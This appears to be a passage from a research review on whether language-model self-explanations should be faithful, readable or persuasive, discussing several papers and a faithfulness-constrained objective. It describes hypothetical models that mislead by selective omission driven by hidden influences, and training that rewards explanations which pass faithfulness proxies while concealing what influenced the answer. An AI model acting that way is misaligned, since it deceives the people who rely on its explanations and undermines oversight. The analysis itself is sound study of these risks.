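Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to be actionable, meaning they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. Yet they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, whose value doesn't come from revealing how the model reached its conclusion. If a self-explanation's value comes from the argument it makes, it is hard to see why an unfaithful one would be unsafe to act on.

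The two claims are compatible if they apply to different uses of an explanation. Suppose a doctor accepts a model's prediction of epilepsy because its stated reasons seem sound. The doctor is relying on the model's judgement, and if those reasons played no part in it, they aren't evidence that the judgement is good. If the model instead only lists findings in the patient's record that count for and against epilepsy, the doctor can check the record and decide what the findings mean. Their medical significance doesn't depend on how the model found them.

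Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest something close to the second arrangement, in which a model would produce arguments and a person would make the final decision. Those arguments would not be self-explanations, because the model would have made no decision to explain. They also want self-explanations to help people audit and contest decisions that a model made on its own. That use does require faithfulness, because a person who contests a decision needs to know what it was based on.

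Hidden influences can still do harm when explanations are treated as arguments. A model that favours epilepsy because of the weekday could list only true findings but leave out most of those that point to other diagnoses. The doctor can verify each listed finding but may not notice the omissions. Asking for evidence for and against the diagnosis helps only if the model searches equally hard for both.

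Their position has a further difficulty, because they also reject the existing tests of faithfulness as unsuitable for language models. If faithfulness is necessary for safe action and nobody can test it reliably, people can't tell which explanations are safe to act on. That is a practical reason to prefer arguments that readers can check for themselves.

Another of their proposals avoids the conflict. They note that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to understand, and suggest using a language model to put the output of a more faithful method into plain words. The wording can then be checked against the original output, and they recommend making this an explicit step because a language model may add causes or leave some out.

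### Three meanings of plausibility

These works use "plausibility" for at least three properties.

- Readability: the reader can follow the explanation.
- Agreement with human reasoning: the explanation gives the reasons a person would give.
- Persuasiveness: the explanation makes the reader more likely to accept the answer.

Readability, similarity to expert reasoning and persuasiveness are different properties, and an explanation can have one without the others. "I predicted epilepsy because the appointment was on a Monday" is readable, but no doctor would reason that way or find it persuasive. Technical language may persuade patients who can't follow it.

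Definitions of plausibility vary. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) calls an explanation plausible if a person can reason about it, which is close to readability. Jin and colleagues define plausibility as the similarity between the model's explanation and a human one. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) has a scoring guide that lets evaluators mark down a justification if its evidence seems implausible to them, and acknowledges that using plausibility as a criterion might encourage deception. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) bases plausibility on whether an explanation fits the user's understanding of how the model works.

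The next table sets out each position on the three properties.

| | Readability | Agreement with human reasoning | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and Goldberg | Require it | Leave it to the reader to judge | Reject it as a goal |
| Wang and Wang | Don't discuss it | Reject it as the only measure | Don't discuss it |
| Jin and colleagues | Support it | Accept it in how the model decides, but not as a goal for explanations | Accept it only if it depends on correctness |
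| Agarwal and colleagues | Want it in teaching | Want it in teaching | Want it in interactive uses |
| Miller | Requires it | Notes that people prefer it | Allows it in some cases |
| Herrewijnen and colleagues | Require it | Want measures that allow for several human views | Treat it as a risk |

Nobody in the table opposes readability. The hazard argument is about the other two properties, agreement with human reasoning and persuasiveness. According to this argument, rewarding agreement makes explanations more persuasive, and persuasive explanations of wrong answers mislead people. The 5! example and the argument that an explanation must inform its reader are mostly about readability. Separating these meanings of plausibility removes most of the conflict between the two arguments.

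Jin and colleagues show that an explanation can become easier to understand without matching human reasoning more closely. In their example, a model distinguishes bees from flies using a feature that people wouldn't choose. A highlighted patch on the image puzzles viewers. Adding a sentence that describes the feature lets them follow the model's reasoning, although they still wouldn't reason that way themselves.

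Two disagreements remain. The first is over persuasion. Agarwal and colleagues want explanations that "convince and appeal to users" in interactive uses, while Jacovi and Goldberg would object to persuasive explanations in any use. The second is over putting a model's reasons into words. The bee model's feature was easy to describe, but a language model's answer may depend on patterns for which people have no words. A readable explanation would then have to approximate those patterns with familiar concepts, which would make it less faithful. None of the researchers discussed here says how much of this loss is acceptable.

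The meanings of plausibility are also harder to separate in training than in definitions. A rater may prefer an explanation because it is clearer, because they agree with it or because it convinces them, and a reward model trained on such choices combines these reasons into a single score. Studies can ask about them separately. For *SelfExplain* (2021), 14 people judged explanations of 50 film-review excerpts and gave separate ratings for understandability and trust. A stricter test of readability would ask people what reason the explanation gives, whether or not they think it is a good one. An explanation that gives a bad reason, such as the weekday, could then get full marks if people understood it.

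### Faithfulness as a condition

One compromise is to rank the goals. Developers would set a minimum level of faithfulness, *τ*, and look for the most readable explanation that meets it:

$$\max_e \; R(e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(e) \ge \tau$$

Here *R* measures the readability of an explanation *e*, and *F* measures its faithfulness. Setting a minimum for faithfulness differs from adding up weighted rewards, where a gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another. Suppose one explanation scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for readability, while another scores 0.4 and 0.95. The second has the higher equally weighted sum, 1.35 to 1.2, but only the first meets a minimum of 0.7 for faithfulness.

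Much of the literature supports some version of this ranking. Wang and Wang write that explanations should first be faithful. Jin and colleagues treat faithfulness as the basic test for any explanation method, with further tests that depend on the method's purpose. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that safe action depends on faithfulness. But both those who see plausibility as a hazard and those who see it as a legitimate second goal would have objections to the ranking.

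Jacovi and Goldberg would probably say that readability can't come second. If readers misunderstand a faithful explanation, as with the coded highlights, they form a false belief about the model. Requiring a minimum level of readability would answer this objection, but it would leave some decisions with no acceptable explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg would also object to measuring readability by asking whether an explanation is convincing.

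Wang and Wang would question whether anyone can apply the condition, since they advise researchers not to claim faithfulness for deep networks until it can be verified. Herrewijnen and colleagues have similar doubts about language models. In practice, *F* would have to be an existing proxy for faithfulness, and training for readability could then favour explanations that read well and pass the proxy test without being faithful. Under Cheah and colleagues' reward, for instance, an explanation earned full marks for agreeing with a colleague's answer, even though it did not admit that the colleague had influenced the model.

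Jin and colleagues might accept the ranking but also want to check whether people can tell when the model is wrong. They recommend capping the number of plausible explanations for wrong predictions and telling users how often to expect such explanations.

Miller's work suggests a different objection, that a high minimum for faithfulness could rule out the short, selective explanations people find useful, because every omission makes an explanation less complete. The contrast in the user's question can guide what to leave out. A patient who asks why the model predicted epilepsy rather than migraine needs only the factors that favoured epilepsy. Measuring faithfulness against that narrower question would let a short answer meet the minimum.

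Agarwal and colleagues could object that a fixed minimum is too strict for low-stakes uses. Developers could set a lower *τ* for those uses, and a worked solution for a student wouldn't need to meet the minimum. When no explanation of a decision reaches the minimum, the system could still offer evidence for and against the answer, as long as it didn't present this as an account of how the model decided.
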